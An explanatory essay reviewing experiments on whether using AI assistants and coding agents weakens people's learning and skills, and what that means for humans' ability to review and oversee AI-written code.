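In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI helped students learn on average. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, it was still 3.9 points ahead.

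Most of the students who used AI had it explain things, and only 9% mainly had it write for them. The gains lasted for those who used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write. But as in Shen and Tamkin's study, the students chose how to use it, and 9% is probably about seven people. The conditions also encouraged learning more than Shen and Tamkin's did, because the students' pay depended on their performance and they weren't told to hurry. Both groups spent the same time on average, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

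The type of task may matter as much as the incentives. Contractor and Reyes tested students on facts and ideas they could learn by reading, so help with the essay left them more time for the material on the test. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants practiced by writing and correcting code, and the assistant could do all of that for them.

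## Does weaker learning mean weaker human oversight of AI?

Shen and Tamkin were interested in a quiz about Trio because of what it might imply for human oversight, which means people checking, correcting and, if need be, stopping what an AI system does. They compare programmers with factory workers who moved from manual labour to supervising robots and stayed responsible for the product. Their argument has five steps:

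1. AI writes a growing share of code.
2. People have to check that code, at least where mistakes are costly.
3. To check it, they must be able to find faults, read code and understand the concepts behind it.
4. People acquire these skills largely by doing the work.
5. When AI does the work, people acquire less skill.

The experiment tested only the last step, for one library and in a session of about an hour. No participant had to decide whether AI-written code was fit to use. The debugging questions, where the control group had its largest lead, come closest to that task. But someone who gets a debugging question already knows that the code has a fault, while a reviewer usually has to notice it unprompted. Participants in Sankaranarayanan's repair test also knew that their program was broken. Both experiments make it plausible that people who learn with AI will miss more faults, but neither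 measured whether they do.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Shen and Tamkin studied whether people fail to acquire a skill, using participants who had no skill in Trio. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report for the journal *Nature*, instead presents the experiment as evidence of deskilling, which means losing a skill one already had.

Better evidence of deskilling comes from a study of Polish doctors in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, which Lenharo describes. The doctors, who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, received an AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, on the camera image, but they had it only on some days. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it in the three months afterwards. If the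 patients were similar in both periods, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one of every 17 patients they examined without the AI.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out changes in which patients came for examination or how busy the doctors were, and Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, says more studies are needed. Lenharo also cites a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software (not AI) for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

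Oversight would suffer sooner if AI erodes existing skills than if it only keeps newcomers from learning. Most senior programmers learned their trade before AI could write much code, so companies can rely on them for years if only newcomers are affected. If experienced programmers' skills also erode as quickly as the colonoscopy figures suggest, reviewers who are competent today could get worse within months. No study described here shows such a decline in programmers. But most of Shen and Tamkin's participants were experienced programmers, so experience may not protect reviewers from gaps in their knowledge of newer tools.

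### Are coding agents worse than chat assistants?

Shen and Tamkin predict that a coding agent would harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did. In the screen recordings, participants reread the instructions and rewrote their questions before sending them, which may have helped them understand the task. People who use an agent can skip much of that. The prediction is reasonable, but time spent on questions isn't enough to produce learning, since the "iterative debuggers" sent many queries and had the lowest quiz scores.

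Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what people understand after working with an agent. They had 54 computer-science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half had a coding agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject the changes. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know that questions would follow.

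The agent group finished faster, and their pages met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short excerpts of it. The agent group scored much lower (d above 0.80, p < 0.002).

Half of the questions tested recall, such as which functions the program contained. These matter less for oversight because a reviewer has the code on the screen. The rest tested whether participants understood what a piece of code was for, or how the page would behave if someone changed the code. The agent group did worse on the questions about purpose, but there was no reliable gap on the questions about changes, which are arguably the closest to a reviewer's work.

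The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own page: another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone could use only the limited chatbot. The agent group did about as well as the other group, and perhaps slightly better, although they understood their code less. Balepur and colleagues explain that these students had better code to build on, thanks to the agent, which made up for their weaker understanding. After the researchers adjusted for how well the first version worked, the agent group did worse than the other group.

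That adjustment is open to doubt. A student of almost any ability could get a working page from the agent, but a student who produced one with the limited chatbot was probably a good programmer. Comparing students whose first versions worked equally well therefore means comparing average agent users with strong chatbot users. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for scores on a 12-question test of web programming, but a test that short can remove only part of the difference. The unadjusted result is more reliable, and it shows that students who understood their code less could still make three small changes to a small program.

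Balepur and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle Shen and Tamkin's prediction either. Its chatbot refused to write a complete solution, which Shen and Tamkin's chat assistant could do. The experiment therefore compared using an agent with writing most of the code by hand, and an ordinary chat assistant might have harmed understanding just as much as the agent did. Balepur and colleagues also note that they measured whether people understand their own program, while Shen and Tamkin measured a skill people could use elsewhere. Programmers need both for oversight, because they have to answer for the code they submit and also review code that colleagues produced with AI.

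In the chatbot group, students who knew more about web programming produced better pages, while in the agent group, novices' pages worked as well as experts'. But the novices in the agent group understood their pages less, so a manager who looks only at whether the code works couldn't tell which of that group's students were able to check it.

### Can AI explain the code instead?

People who can't follow AI-written code could ask an AI to explain it. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested whether explanations help. Twenty students each read six pieces of Java code, 30 to 70 lines long, and had access to Google's Gemini for three of the pieces. After each piece, they answered four questions without AI. They averaged 3.22 correct answers for the pieces they read with access to Gemini and 3.23 for the others.

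The questions were too easy to reveal much. Students got full marks on about half the tasks, which left little room for AI to help. White and colleagues say they found no evidence of a benefit, but that doesn't mean there is none. The result doesn't show harm either, although roughly a quarter of the students reported reading Gemini's explanations instead of the code. The questions also didn't test whether students would notice wrong explanations.

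White and colleagues also measured mental effort. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more of their attention. Reaction times were 11% longer when students had AI, and 7% longer during the questions, when they no longer had it. The students didn't rate the work as any harder. Part of the delay may come from dividing attention between the code and a second screen, but a reviewer who uses AI would have to do that too.

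### More output than anyone can read

These experiments concern programs short enough to read in full. At companies that use agents heavily, that is no longer realistic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's own staff. By August 2026, agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In a commentary on the report, Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the reading time by department, at 250 words a minute:

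| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

At that reading speed, 424 hours comes to more than six million words. Even an engineer who read twice as fast would need 212 hours, and a week has only 168. Much of this text is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to see. But somebody has to decide which parts to read, and people who know where faults tend to occur would probably choose better.

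Employees respond with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hochstein notes that some employees have one agent review another's output.

A similar strain appears outside Anthropic, which is an unusual company. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records of programmers' work at about 700 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at companies that had adopted them with changes at those that hadn't yet. After companies adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces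 of work for review. The number of finished tasks didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review, in which programmers check a colleague's work before the company uses it. Reviews took longer, more submissions needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that human bottlenecks weaken the gains from AI, and they estimate that extra AI effort is a poor substitute for missing human effort.

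These findings are partly reassuring because people at these companies were still reading submissions and sending some back. They also show why companies would want to shorten reviews. Less skilled reviewers would presumably need even more time or let more faults through, but Chen and Stratton's records measure what reviewers did, not how much they understood.

### Could people oversee AI without reading its code?

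Few programmers read the machine code into which a compiler translates their programs, and they manage well without that skill. Knowledge of Trio could go the same way. On this view, the AI group failed to learn something that people will soon have no reason to know. (The comparison with compilers has limits. A compiler follows fixed rules, while an AI has to interpret a request that may be ambiguous.)

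Some evidence suggests that a coding background already matters less than it did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used an AI classifier to assess from the transcripts whether people had achieved what they wanted. The strictest measure also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time by this measure, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. With partial successes included, the figures were 89% and 88%.

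Knowledge of the task itself made more difference. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions met the strictest measure, compared with 28% to 33% when the user was rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script must follow and spots the case it gets wrong. The accountant is overseeing the AI by checking its results, without reading the code.

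But a session can count as a success even if the code contains a serious fault that nobody noticed. Someone who can't read code may confirm that it works because it appears to. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts, and the classifier treated users who corrected Claude as more expert. The study therefore shows that people without a coding background can get what they ask for, but not whether they would notice if something was wrong with it.

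Tests are the usual way to find faults without reading every line. A test runs the program on a chosen case and compares the result with the right answer, and AI can write tests too. Suppose an online shop has one item left. Its program checks the stock, waits for the payment service and then reduces the stock by one. If the program is asynchronous, it can start a second customer's order while it waits, when the stock count is still one. Both customers then pay for the same item. A test that tries one customer at a time will pass, and someone who doesn't know that the program can switch orders while it waits may not think to ask for a test with overlapping orders.

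An AI reviewer might well catch this fault, perhaps more reliably than a tired programmer. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes researchers who expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks. But somebody still has to judge whether the reviewer is good enough, for example by planting known faults in some code and counting how many it finds. This takes only a few people who understand such faults well. Oversight could therefore survive a fall in the average programmer's skill, provided that some people still acquire the skill and have the authority to act on what they find.

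There is little direct evidence on how well people judge AI's tests and reviews, or how much their own skill matters. One indirect measure is how often engineers remove AI-written code. According to a Korean summary of Wilmers and colleagues' report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), engineers at Anthropic deleted or reversed agent-written code about as often as code written by people. This suggests that the agents' code is no worse, but code with faults that no reviewer noticed would stay in place and be counted as good.

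### Which remedies have been tested?

In its post on the experiment, Anthropic suggests using learning modes, such as the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code and Study Mode in ChatGPT, which are meant to help users understand their work as they do it. It cites no trial of either product's modes. The closest test is Sankaranarayanan's experiment, in which novices who had to explain the AI's code did far better on the later repair task than those who used AI freely. Despite its flaws, that experiment is the best evidence so far for any remedy.

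Balepur and colleagues propose agents that write shorter, more readable code, object when users just copy the task into the prompt, and involve people more in reviewing changes. They haven't tested these proposals, and base them on comparisons within the agent group. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt. But the seven also knew more about web programming beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

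A learning mode helps only if people use it. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it to the chatbot, mainly because it was quick and easy. An employer could require such a mode, or set aside working time for study, as Goedecke suggests. None of the experiments described here tested protected study time. Mori told Lenharo that medicine has no "established solution against deskilling right now" either.

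Anthropic also advises managers to design work so that engineers keep learning, but doesn't say how. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), using data from Wilmers and colleagues, reports that the share of juniors among Anthropic's own technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, although its total technical staff kept growing. Interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also pointed to reduced hiring, with few layoffs. Better learning tools can't help people who never get the jobs where they would have learned. Wilmers and colleagues list Anthropic's measures for existing staff, including moving people whose jobs are at risk into new roles, but concede that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".
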